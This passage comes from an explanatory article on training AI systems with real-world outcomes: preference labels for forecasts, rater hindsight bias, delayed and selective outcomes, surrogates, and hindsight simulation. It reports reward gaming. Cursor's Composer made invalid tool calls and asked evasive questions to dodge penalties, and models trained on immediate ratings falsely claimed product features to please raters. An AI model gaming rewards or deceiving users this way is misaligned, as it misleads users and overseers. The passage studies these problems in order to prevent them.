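| 50% and 70% | 60% | 50% to 60% |
| 70% and 90% | 80% | 50% to 80% |
| 90% and 98% | 94% | 50% to 94% |

This may explain how the training improved accuracy despite the flaw. A model that often answers near 50% produces pairs like those in the first two rows, and the labels mostly push it towards the correct side. The same labels become harmful as the forecasts become more extreme. Turtel and colleagues generated their pairs once, from the original models. A developer who generated new pairs from each newly trained model would move down the table and end with a model that answers 100% whenever an event is more likely than not.

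More answers per question don't help. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) cites a proof that when preferences depend on something the learner can't observe, a Bradley-Terry fit to uniformly drawn pairs ranks the options by their average chance of winning (the Borda count in voting theory), not by their expected value. An outcome that is still unknown when the model answers is one such unobserved factor. If three answers give the merger a 50%, 70% and 90% chance, they win 30%, 50% and 70% of their comparisons, so the 90% answer gets the highest reward.

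### The same problem in forecasting contests

Many forecasting contests score every entry with a proper scoring rule but give a prize only to the best score, so contestants care about finishing ahead of the others. In *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007) modelled forecasters who care about both their score and their rank. They showed that a forecaster who wants to beat a rival should typically exaggerate towards 0 or 1, and that well-calibrated forecasters who do this will look overconfident.

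*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) describes two forecasters, one who privately believes an event has an 80% chance and another who believes it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so she thinks she has a 20% chance of winning. Claiming 95% instead would raise that to 80%, because she would then win if the event happens.

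Andrew Landgraf, who won a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games, told the organisers that he had modelled the other entries as well as the games. He then searched for the submission most likely to finish in the top five, which is not necessarily the most accurate one.

A language model doesn't have to work out any such strategy, because training on closer-wins labels already favours exaggerated answers.

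Changing the rule for picking the winner can't fully solve this if the rule is deterministic, meaning that the forecasts and the outcome settle who wins. Witkowski and colleagues prove that no deterministic rule always makes honesty strictly the best policy. With one yes-or-no event and a rival whose forecast is fixed, any forecast either always wins, wins only on a "yes", wins only on a "no", or never wins. A forecaster can state infinitely many probabilities, so many of them must win in exactly the same cases, and the honest one can't always be strictly better than the rest.

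### Deciding the label by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues get round the theorem by making the winner partly a matter of chance. Everyone starts with an equal chance of the prize, and a forecaster's chance then rises or falls according to how their score compares with the average of everyone else's. They adapted this from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), who in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules* proposed paying each forecaster the difference between their own score and the others' average. With two forecasters the rule is

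chance that A wins = ½ + ½ × (score of A − score of B)

where the scores come from a proper rule and run from 0 to 1. One minus the Brier score will do.

They designed this for people competing for a prize and don't discuss preference labels. Applying it to labels extends their theory, and the figures below come from the formula, not from a training experiment. Suppose a developer labels the merger pair by choosing the preferred answer at random with these probabilities.

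| Chance that the 70% answer gets the label | If the merger closes | If it fails | On average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer wins | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| Lottery | 46% | 66% | 52% |

The better forecast now wins most of the labels. In general, if the true chance is p and the answers state a and b, the answer stating a wins with an average chance of

½ + ½ × [(b − p)² − (a − p)²]

This is highest when a equals p, whatever the other answer states, so exaggeration no longer pays.

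If the rule divided each score by the total instead of subtracting one score from the other, the chances would still add up to 100%. But the total depends on the outcome, so forecasters would gain by leaning towards the less likely result. GRPO's division by the standard deviation distorts forecasts for a related reason, but it makes them too extreme.

The developer also has to choose a score, because proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasts differently. The Brier and spherical scores are both proper, but when the true chance is 70%, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 51% above one of 90%, and the spherical score does the reverse. The log score can't be used because it is unbounded. Witkowski and colleagues prove that, under mild technical conditions, no contest rule that rewards honest forecasting can reliably favour whichever forecaster an unbounded score rates as better.

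### What the lottery costs

A win rate of 52% is a very weak signal. To be 95% sure that the better answer collects more labels, a developer would need about 1,700 independent mergers, but only about 60 if it compared the two answers' average Brier scores instead. A different lottery wouldn't help much, because Witkowski and colleagues also prove that about 52% is the maximum for two forecasters and one event. This limit applies, again under mild technical conditions, to any rule that encourages honest forecasts, treats both forecasters alike and favours the more accurate one.

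The lottery is more likely to pick the better answer when each answer contains several forecasts. For contests with many events, Witkowski and colleagues hold one lottery per event and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent events grows, the chance of picking the most accurate forecaster approaches 100%, but slowly. If two business plans each contained ten independent forecasts as close as those for the merger, the better plan would win about 55% of the time.

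Most of the loss comes from the random draw, and a developer can skip the draw. Instead of recording one winner, it can keep the lottery's probability w as a fractional label and minimise

−w × log σ(gap) − (1 − w) × log σ(−gap)

where the gap is the reward of the first answer minus the reward of the second. For the merger pair, w would be 0.46 if the deal closed and 0.66 if it failed. On average this loss is the same as with drawn labels, so it has the same optimum, but the only noise left is in the outcome itself. The number of mergers needed falls back to about 60.

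The reward that fits these labels is higher for the 70% answer by ln(0.52/0.48), or 0.08. That is twice the difference between the answers' expected Brier scores, and the factor is always about two when the expected scores are close. Training on fractional labels therefore teaches the model nearly the same thing as using the Brier score as the reward, but less directly.

Using the score directly is simpler if the developer can run reinforcement learning, and there is more evidence that it produces calibrated forecasts. The evidence includes the forecasting projects that did this and *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), which found that training on proper scores improved calibration and the ability to tell true hypotheses from false ones. Labels make more sense for a developer who already uses DPO and wants to train on stored answers without generating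 new ones.

*Know When You're Wrong* (2026) argues that DPO itself makes models overconfident, because it rewards only the preferred answer's advantage over the rejected one. This overconfidence is in the probability a model assigns to its own words, not the percentage it writes in a forecast, so changing how the labels are decided wouldn't address the problem.

### People who know how it turned out

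All of these methods need answers that state a probability. Most plans and advice don't, so a developer who wants to relabel them has to ask someone to judge which of the two old answers was better after reading what happened. People tend to give too much weight to a single result, as the closer-wins rule does.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments on outcome bias. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients die from it. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the odds were identical and the instructions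 asked them to judge the thinking behind the decision. Of eight students asked afterwards, seven said that the outcome should not count, but the ratings of those seven still showed the bias.

Another experiment used gambles in which the decision maker clearly knew only the odds. A man could choose between $200 and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the choice to gamble at 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. The outcome of the option he rejected also affected their ratings. They rated taking the safe $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. A relabeller who learns how the rejected option turned out could make the same mistake.

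In the last experiment, the unlucky person was the better decision maker. Students imagined that a classmate was choosing decks of cards for both of them, and that each of them would get $20 for a red card. One deck was half red, and the mystery deck had an unknown mix. In two of the four conditions, the classmate drew first from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after drawing black, which suggests that the mystery deck has few red cards, but not after drawing red. When the classmate won both times, 13 students became more willing to let that person choose again and one became less willing. When the classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

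In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated the bypass case online with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. Participants rated the doctor's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, a difference of 1.1 standard deviations. Only 44 thought the outcome should not count, and even they rated the decision 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure. Telling relabellers to ignore the outcome is therefore unlikely to be enough, and many may disagree with the instruction.

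The replication tested a single medical case. Neither study included people who were told no outcome, so it isn't known how much of the gap comes from rewarding good luck and how much from punishing bad luck.

Comparing two answers side by side may strengthen outcome bias. In *Overcoming the outcome bias*, Sezer, Zhang and colleagues (2016) described one person who had fair intentions but got a bad result and another who had selfish intentions but got a good one. People gave more weight to results when judging the two together than when judging each alone, the opposite of what the researchers expected. Drawing attention to the intentions before revealing the results reduced the bias. One of the paper's four co-authors, Francesca Gino, has since faced allegations of falsified data in other work. On Many Co-Authors, a site where her collaborators report who collected their data, the other three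 state that she was not involved in collecting data for any of these experiments.

This is only indirect evidence about labelling, because intentions differ from the quality of advice. Still, it suggests that relabellers should score each answer separately and let software compare the scores.

### What seemed likely at the time

Outcome bias occurs even when people know the odds. When people judge real advice, they usually have to estimate the odds, and knowing the result can change their estimate. Fischhoff (1975), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, gave students in Israel short accounts of events they were unlikely to know about, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal. Each account came with four possible outcomes. Some students didn't learn the result. Others were told, often falsely, that one of the four had happened.

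In one comparison, students who didn't know the result gave a British victory a 34% chance, while those who read that the British had won said it had been 57% likely. Across 24 such comparisons, being told that an outcome had happened always raised its estimated probability, by 10.8 points on average. When Fischhoff asked other students to answer as they would have without knowing the result, the increase was still 9.2 points.

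A shift of this size could decide a label. Suppose a relabeller is comparing the 70% and 90% answers, and would have put the merger at 70% in March. After learning that it closed, the relabeller thinks it was 81% likely all along. That is just above the 80% midpoint, so the 90% answer looks better. If the merger fails, the estimate drops to 59% and the 70% answer looks better. The relabeller tried to judge the forecasts by the odds but gave the same labels as the closer-wins rule.

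The reported result also changed which facts students thought were relevant. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to a sentence about British officers learning caution than did students who read that the Gurkas had won. Similarly, a relabeller who knows that a regulator blocked the merger may think a passing remark about regulators was the best part of an answer.

Replications of this kind of experiment have produced conflicting estimates of the effect's size. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a page in a catalogue of replications, lists one success and two failures. The success, by Chen and colleagues in 2021, had 890 participants and found a difference of 0.60 standard deviations. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), had 431 participants in Brazil and found no significant difference in its main test, and a difference of only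 0.12 standard deviations when it pooled all the comparisons. The 11-point shift could therefore be too large for today's raters, though the evidence for outcome bias is more secure.

People's memory of their own forecasts isn't reliable either. In a further study that Fischhoff describes, people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. Months later, if they thought an event had happened, they remembered giving it a higher probability than they had. A developer who wants to know what a rater thought before the outcome was known therefore has to store the rater's answer at the time.

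### Judging advice by what was knowable

Baron and Hershey recommend reviewing a decision from the decision maker's viewpoint at the time, by sorting information according to who had it. Suppose a model advised someone to take a job in another city, and the employer closed six months later.

| Who has the information | Example | Use in judging the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Both the adviser and the judge | The salary, the user's savings, the employer's published accounts | The main basis for the verdict |
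| Only the adviser | Something the model knew about the employer but left out of its answer | The outcome may hint at it |
| Only the judge | The employer closed | None, for this one decision |

The middle row is why outcomes are sometimes relevant. If a judge can't see what the adviser knew, a bad result is some evidence that the adviser knew of a danger or handled it badly. A developer can let the judge see much of this information by storing the documents the model read and the reasoning it wrote, but those records won't include everything the model learned in training.

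Judging advice also requires a category for facts that the adviser didn't know but could have found out. This category matters less in the experiments, which gave people all the relevant facts. Suppose a newspaper had reported in February that the employer was missing payroll, and the model could search the web. Advice given in March that didn't mention this was poor, and would have been poor even if the employer had survived. But if the first sign of trouble came in May, the closure is no reason to mark the advice down.

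One rater, who doesn't know the outcome, could judge both answers using only documents from before the advice and write down how likely the main risks were. A second person, who does know the outcome, would then look for facts that both answers missed and find a dated source for each. The first rater would see only the facts that were available when the advice was given, along with some that point to the opposite outcome, so that the selection doesn't reveal what happened. This way, nobody has to try to forget the outcome, which people seem to do badly.

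When a relabeller is unsure of the odds, the outcome should still affect the label, but usually less than people let it. Suppose the relabeller thinks the merger's true chance of closing was either 70% or 90%, and considers the two equally likely. The merger is 0.9/0.7 times as likely to close if 90% was right, so a closing should raise the relabeller's confidence in the 90% answer from 50% to 56%, while a failure should lower it to 25%.

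These small changes add up over many similar cases. One employer's closure is weak evidence of whether a piece of advice was good, but if 40 out of 100 users who joined companies in a similar financial position lost their jobs within a year, raters can use that figure the next time someone asks about such an offer.

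## When outcomes are missing or arrive in a biased order

A count such as 40 lost jobs among 100 users helps the next user only if those 100 are typical of everyone who got the advice. Often they aren't, because some results come in sooner than others and users who rejected the advice have no result to report. The advice may also have changed the outcome being predicted, or the result that matters may be years away.

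### Questions that resolve early

Suppose a developer writes 100 questions on 1 January about whether different events will happen by the end of the year. Forty of the events will happen, ten in each quarter. By the end of March, ten questions have resolved "yes" and 90 are still open, because a question like this can't resolve "no" before its deadline. If the developer trains a model only on the resolved questions, every answer in the data is "yes", and a proper scoring rule pushes the model's forecasts towards 100%. Counting the open questions as "no" pushes the forecasts towards 10%.

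The error is smaller but persists if the developer keeps adding questions. Suppose the developer writes the same number every week for two years, then trains on everything that has resolved. All the first year's questions have resolved, 40% of them "yes". Only a fifth of the second year's questions have resolved, all "yes". The model therefore learns a "yes" rate of 50%.

Lehmann (2025), in *Surprisingly-early bias in forecasts for unscheduled events*, found this bias in Metaculus data from August 2024. Of 2,018 resolved questions, 35 had deadlines still to come. One was whether the Taliban would capture the presidential palace in Kabul by September 2026. Including those 35 questions made events look 1.47 percentage points more frequent for the same forecasts. In a simulation, even a forecaster who knew every true probability seemed to forecast too low until the last deadline had passed.

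The direction of the bias depends on how the question is worded. The question "Will the chief executive still be in office in December?" can only resolve early as "no". If a dataset mixes questions like this with questions that can only resolve early as "yes", its overall share of "yes" answers could look normal, but a model trained on it could still learn the wrong rate for each kind.

The simplest remedy is to use only questions whose deadline had passed when the developer collected the outcomes, even if this means discarding known answers. Paleka and colleagues likewise recommend testing forecasters only on questions for which every possible answer can be checked by the collection date. The deadline has to be the one stated in the question. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) warns that selecting questions by how long they actually took to resolve brings the bias back, because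 those that resolved quickly will include many events that happened sooner than anyone could reasonably expect.

This rule can mean a long wait. The US Geological Survey published 30-year earthquake forecasts for California in 2008, and Lehmann sees no real alternative to waiting until 2038 to score them. A probability for each year would have helped. Similarly, a model could give the merger's chances of closing by the end of April, May and June, and the developer could score the first on 1 May.

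Early resolution can also distort the scoring. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) describes a rule that weights each forecaster's Brier score by the share of the question's open period in which they took part. If a question due to run for 100 days resolves on day 10, people who forecast on all ten days get full weight instead of a tenth. The score for a high early probability therefore counts fully if the event happens right away and very little if it doesn't, so the rule is no longer proper.

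A team can check whether its outcome data are biased by comparing each question's deadline with the date it collected the outcomes. If nearly all the questions with deadlines after that date have the same answer, the data are biased.

### Modelling the delay

Online advertisers have a similar problem because people may buy something weeks after they see an ad. *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) dealt with delays of up to a month by adding a second model, which estimates how long purchases take. Someone who hasn't bought anything yet either never will or hasn't got round to it. If p is the chance that an event ever happens, and G is the share of such events that happen within the time elapsed so far, then

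P(nothing has happened yet) = (1 − p) + p × (1 − G) = 1 − pG

In the example of the 100 questions, G is 1/4 after three months. Ten events in 100 questions means p/4 is 10%, so p is 40%, which is the correct rate. Each question still open has a 0.3/0.9, or 33%, chance of ending in "yes", so it can enter the training data as one third of a "yes" and two thirds of a "no".

The estimate of p depends on the estimate of G. A team that wrongly believed half of such events happen in the first three months would estimate p at 20%. The team can't tell from the March data which estimate of G is right, so it also needs older questions whose full time period has passed.

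*Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (Ktena, Myana and colleagues, 2019) describes a system for Twitter's ads, where even a five-minute delay in updating the model could do serious damage. The system immediately adds every ad to the training data as a "no click" example, then adds a second example labelled "click" if a click arrives. With 100 ads and 40 clicks, this would produce 140 examples, of which only 29% are clicks. But the ratio of "click" to "no click" examples is 40 to 100, which equals the true click rate, so a developer can correct for the duplication. In live tests, training with this correction raised revenue per thousand requests by 55% over training that ignored the delay. *A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (Yasui and Fujita, 2020) also improved on an existing method by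 reweighting the examples.

Twitter had hundreds of millions of examples, and most clicks arrive quickly. A developer with a few hundred questions that take a year to resolve would probably do better to wait for the outcomes, or to use crowd forecasts until they arrive.

Sometimes the event is over but nobody has published the result. Han and colleagues acknowledge that discarding such questions after one failed attempt wastes answers that appear later. It also introduces bias if late answers differ from prompt ones, for instance because organisers postponed the event. A team can check for this bias by looking up a sample of discarded questions a week later and comparing their answers with those of the questions it kept.

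### Advice that nobody followed

Waiting doesn't reveal the outcome of advice the user rejected. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem while consulting for a small-loans company. The company had repayment records only for applicants its loan officers had approved, so it could check where an AI system would have refused a loan that an officer granted, but not where it would have granted a loan that an officer refused.

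*The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem. A model trained on the company's records learns how likely approved applicants are to repay, which is a different quantity from how likely applicants in general are to repay. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) writes the two as P(Y | X, D = 1) and P(Y | X), where Y is the outcome, X is what the model knows about the person and D is the human decision.

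If a chatbot shows a user one of two career plans, the developer never learns how the other would have turned out. The label or reward model that chose between the plans also determined which outcome the developer could observe. Forecasts that nobody acts on don't have this problem. The developer can score both merger answers in July even if the user saw only one.

Suppose a model advises 1,000 users to take a job in another city, and users with savings are both more willing to go and more likely to do well.

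| | Users | Took the job | Job worked out |
|---|---|---|---|
| With savings | 500 | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| Without savings | 500 | 150 | 60 (40%) |

The job worked out for 420 of the 600 who took it, or 70%. If all 1,000 had gone and each group had done equally well, the figure would have been 60%. Weighting recovers this by dividing each group's successes by the share of the group that followed the advice:

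360/0.9 + 60/0.3 = 600 successes in 1,000

*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) states the conditions for this kind of correction. Among people with the same recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been, and every such group must have some chance of having its outcomes observed. The first condition is hard to guarantee. If most of the users without savings who moved had a relative to live with, 40% is too high for those who stayed, and weighting by savings won't correct it. Without any assumption about the 400 who stayed, the data show only that the success rate would have been between 42% and 82% if everyone had moved.

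Random assignment requires fewer assumptions. A developer can't make people move house, but it can randomly choose which of two reasonable answers to show them and later ask everyone how things went. It then compares everyone who saw one answer with everyone who saw the other, whether or not they followed it, so users' choices don't bias the comparison. This measures the effect of giving the advice, which is what the model controls.

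D'Amour describes a related result by Ben-Michael and colleagues. A trial that randomly gives some human decision-makers AI help can measure how much the help changes their error rate, even though the outcomes of refused cases stay hidden. For an AI system deciding alone, the trial gives only a range, which widens with the share of cases that the system would accept but people refused.

Sometimes the people whose decisions determine which outcomes are observed are assigned cases almost at random. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied 758,027 people arrested in New York City, where the judge who decides on bail depends largely on who is on duty. They could see whether defendants missed their court dates only if a judge had released them. So they started with the defendants whom the most lenient fifth of judges released and asked which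 of them a stricter judge should have jailed. The stricter judges jailed 13 percentage points more defendants and reduced missed court dates by 18.7%. Jailing the same number in order of an algorithm's predicted risk would have reduced them by 32.9%.

That comparison doesn't require guessing what jailed people would have done, but the paper's estimate that the algorithm could cut missed court dates by 24.7% without jailing more people does. Achieving that cut would mean releasing some defendants whom judges had jailed, so Kleinberg and colleagues filled in the missing outcomes using similar defendants who had been released. They found signs that the resulting error was small, but the 24.7% estimate still depends on more assumptions than the earlier comparison.

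To detect selective outcomes, a team can compare users who followed the advice with those who didn't, using only what it knew when it gave the advice. It should make the same comparison between users who answered the follow-up survey and those who ignored it. If the groups that follow advice most often also do best, as in the table, the raw success rate is too high.

### Claims that change what happens

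A prediction is performative if making it changes the outcome. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), gives examples in which this makes the prediction more likely or less likely to come true. If a video site predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. If a traffic service predicts that a road will be clear, it sends drivers there, and the road fills up.

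Proper scoring rules reward honesty only if the forecast leaves the outcome alone. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers withdraw their money if a run looks likely. If the system publishes a probability p, the actual chance of a run becomes

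p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

The table applies the Brier score to this formula.

| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Three of these forecasts are honest, meaning that each matches the probability it brings about. Announcing that a run is certain earns the best score, but it is an exaggeration because the announcement only makes a run very likely. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule can favour a dishonest forecast in some such situation, even when only one honest forecast exists. In their simulations, errors of more than 5 to 10% were common.

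Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a new model's error into two parts:

error after release = error on current outcomes + change in error because the outcomes moved

Reducing the first part is ordinary learning. They use the term "steering" for reducing the second part, because the model does better by making the world easier to predict. Most of the forecasting projects described earlier avoid this problem because they train on events that are already over.

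A developer can also remove the incentive to steer by retraining repeatedly, each time treating the outcomes collected under the previous model as fixed. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a model performatively stable if it is the best fit to the outcomes that its own use produces. They prove that repeated retraining reaches such a model if outcomes respond weakly enough to predictions and the loss function is well behaved. A stable model can still lead to a bad result. In the bank example, retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, but retraining from any forecast above 60% leads to 90%, an honest forecast under which the bank probably fails.

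Advice is supposed to change outcomes, so a model isn't at fault just for influencing them. But rewarding results can reward manipulation, as with the fundraising plan that pressures elderly donors. Suppose a developer rewards a career-advice model whenever a user still has the recommended job a year later. The model can earn the reward by finding better matches, but also by recommending jobs that are hard to lose or persuading unhappy users not to leave.

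*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes detecting performative effects with intervention tests, which deliberately vary the prediction. For example, a team could withhold a forecast from a random group of users and see whether their outcomes differ from everyone else's. The paper also cites evidence that when people rely too heavily on a model's predictions, retraining the model on the resulting data increases false alarms.

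### Outcomes too distant to wait for

It may take five years to learn whether career advice was good. A surrogate is a short-term measure, such as whether the user is satisfied after six months, used in place of a distant outcome.

The economist Susan Athey and colleagues developed a widely used version called the surrogate index. An analyst first uses old records to learn how the short-term measure predicts the long-term outcome. The analyst then runs a short experiment, predicts each participant's long-term outcome, and compares the group averages. Suppose that in the old records 70% of people who were satisfied at six months were still glad of their decision after five years, compared with 30% of those who were dissatisfied. In the experiment, 60% of users given advice A are satisfied at six months, and 50% of those given advice B. The predicted five-year figures are

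A: 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 30% = 54%
B: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 30% = 50%

*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three conditions for this to work. The first is a fair comparison between the groups, which random assignment provides. The second, surrogacy, is that once we know a user's background and six-month satisfaction, knowing which advice they got does not improve our prediction of how they will feel after five years. The third, comparability, is that the short-term measure predicts the long-term outcome the same way in the old records as in the experiment.

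Suppose advice A favours jobs with a large signing bonus. The money keeps people happy at six months but is soon spent, and only half of A's satisfied users are still glad after five years. A's true figure is 42%, well below B's. Surrogacy has failed because the advice affected the long-term outcome in a way the short-term measure missed. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes another failure, in which something unrecorded affects both measures. Cheerful people, for example, may be satisfied at both dates wherever they work, so raising satisfaction at six months would raise it at five years by less than the old records suggest. Either problem can produce the surrogate paradox, where a change improves the short-term measure but worsens the long-term outcome.

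*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports the conclusions of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought such reversals were rare in practice. In 200 Netflix experiments, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. A simple early reading of the long-term measure itself was often hard to beat.

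Reversals were more common when platforms changed the quality of their content. Facebook weakened its quality filters, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month the group was more active than other users by most measures, but after two years it was less active. Training an assistant to answer differently also changes content quality, and many of its users' outcomes take far longer than two months to appear, so reversals are probably more common for assistants than the Netflix figure suggests.

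Optimising a surrogate can also make it stop predicting the outcome. One expert gave the example of a platform where activity on day 7 predicts activity on day 60. A team could raise day 7 activity by sending a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Similarly, a language model trained on six-month satisfaction could learn to recommend whatever pleases people for six months, whether or not they stay satisfied afterwards.

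Sigerson and colleagues conclude that a team needs at least some long experiments to validate a surrogate, though even a few are very useful. With those results, the team can group users by their short-term score and check whether, within each group, the version users received still predicts the long-term outcome. If it does, the score is not a valid surrogate. Narrow confidence intervals don't show that a surrogate is valid, because they don't account for errors in the assumptions.

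### What deployed assistants measure

Some companies now train or test their assistants using what people do after an answer. The clearest example is Composer, a coding model from Cursor. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes turning users' reactions into rewards and releasing a new version as often as every five hours. In a randomised comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Feedback arrives within an hour of an edit, so these figures don't show whether the code still worked months later.

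Composer also learned to exploit missing outcomes. Cursor originally discarded examples in which the model made an invalid tool call, such as a faulty command to read a file. The model began making invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Later it began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't be penalised for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed the first problem by counting invalid calls as failures. It caught the second by monitoring how often the model made edits, and then changed the reward.

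An AI adviser could learn to answer hard questions vaguely if its developer discarded every claim that nobody could check, since vague answers would then avoid any penalty. The developer can watch for this by tracking how often the adviser makes checkable claims, separately for easy and hard questions.

Other deployments measure even less of what happens later. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chat model whose developers tried to predict many user reactions but used only two to select training examples, whether the user would continue the conversation and whether they would give a thumbs-up. According to the paper, how to use such signals effectively in reinforcement learning remains an open question. *Grounded in Reality* (2025) describes an assistant that asks about symptoms and recommends over-the-counter medicines. In a four-week live test, it gathered complete information 93% of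 the time and 88% of its questions were good, but neither figure shows whether the medicine helped.

*LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) measured scheduled visits as well as clicks. In a month-long randomised test, a language model reordered the properties that a conversational search service recommended. Clicks rose by 5.3%, and users scheduled more visits. A visit is better evidence of a good recommendation than a click, but it comes well before anyone knows whether the buyer likes living in the property.

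## Showing raters a simulated outcome

When the real result of advice is years away, a developer can use a model to simulate a result, then show it to the rater. Liang and colleagues, whose television example appeared in the first section, call this reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

An answer's foresight value is the benefit a rater expects from it after reading it. An answer can raise this value by changing what the rater believes, even if it doesn't help the user.

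The hindsight value is the expected benefit of what the user does after reading the answer, as estimated by a world model, which predicts what follows from an action. The world model isn't given the answer, so the answer affects the hindsight value only through the decision it leads to.

Suppose a shopper needs a television with 8K resolution, and the listing for the only affordable set omits its resolution. Buying a set with 8K is worth 1, buying one without it is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If a chatbot claims that the set has 8K, the shopper becomes 95% sure that it does and buys it, but only 30% of such sets have 8K.

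| Answer | Shopper's decision | Foresight value | Hindsight value |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It has 8K." | Buys the set | 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 |
| "The listing doesn't say." | Buys nothing | 0 | 0 |

An immediate rating favours the false claim, and a rating based on hindsight value favours the honest answer.

### From question to label

After the assistant answers the user's question, a language model playing the user reasons about the conversation and decides what to do, such as buying one of three TVs or none. The world model then produces the consequence of that decision, for instance that the TV lacks 8K. The rater judges the answer only after seeing the conversation and the consequence. Doing this for two answers to the same question gives an ordinary preference label.

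The developer keeps the world model independent by leaving the conversation out of its prompt, so it receives the user's decision but not the assistant's description of the product.

Liang and colleagues tested two amounts of hindsight. With partial hindsight, the simulated user learns only part of what happened, as a real buyer would. With oracle hindsight, the user learns everything, including facts about the options they rejected.

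### What the theorem covers

The theory deals with how far ahead the rater needs to see. It assumes that the benefit at each step is bounded, that later steps count for less by a constant factor γ, and that the rater chooses between two histories by a logistic formula like the Bradley-Terry one. If the rater sees N steps of what followed, the difference in value that the rater acts on is wrong by at most

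γ^(N+1) × (highest benefit − lowest benefit) / (1 − γ)

The amount of value that N months of hindsight can miss shrinks towards zero as N grows, so the labels approach those of a rater who could see the whole future. This can be slow. If each month counts for 90% as much as the month before, twelve months of hindsight can still miss 25% of the full range of possible value, and getting below 1% takes 43 months.

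The theorem doesn't cover a simulator that predicts the wrong consequence. It also assumes that raters weigh outcomes sensibly, but people give too much weight to a single result.

Liang and colleagues also argue less formally for using an imperfect simulator. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant wrote, so the assistant gains nothing by trying to distort the predicted consequences. In the television example, suppose the world model wrongly puts the chance that the set has 8K at 45% instead of 30%. The false claim then has a hindsight value of −0.10, which is still below 0, so the label is still correct.

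But if the world model estimates the chance at 60%, the false claim is worth 0.20 and beats the honest answer. The assistant can't change the simulator's mistake, but it can exploit it by persuading users to make decisions the simulator overrates. So an imperfect simulator removes the incentive to mislead only if it ranks the user's possible decisions correctly.

### Shopping, restaurants and courses

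The experiments covered three kinds of advice: shopping, choosing a restaurant and choosing an online course. In each case the user had three options, described by a price and eight features, and needed one particular feature. The assistant could see a table of all the features, though some entries were marked "not specified". The user couldn't see the features and had to ask.

For each kind of advice, Liang and colleagues collected 11,000 preference pairs, 10,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, as the user, the world model and the rater.

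They measured true utility much as in the television example. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so paying $1,860 for a suitable set when the cheapest one costs $1,438 scores 0.77.

The table gives the shopping results for Llama-2-7B. Satisfaction runs from −1 to 1.

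| Training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, immediate ratings | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, partial hindsight | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| PPO, immediate ratings | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 |

As training on immediate ratings went on, satisfaction rose and true utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of the simulated shoppers bought something that didn't meet their requirement, so they would have done better to buy nothing. PPO did significantly more harm than DPO, perhaps because it keeps generating new answers and can find ones that please the rater even more. For restaurant and course advice too, immediate ratings lowered true utility and hindsight raised it.

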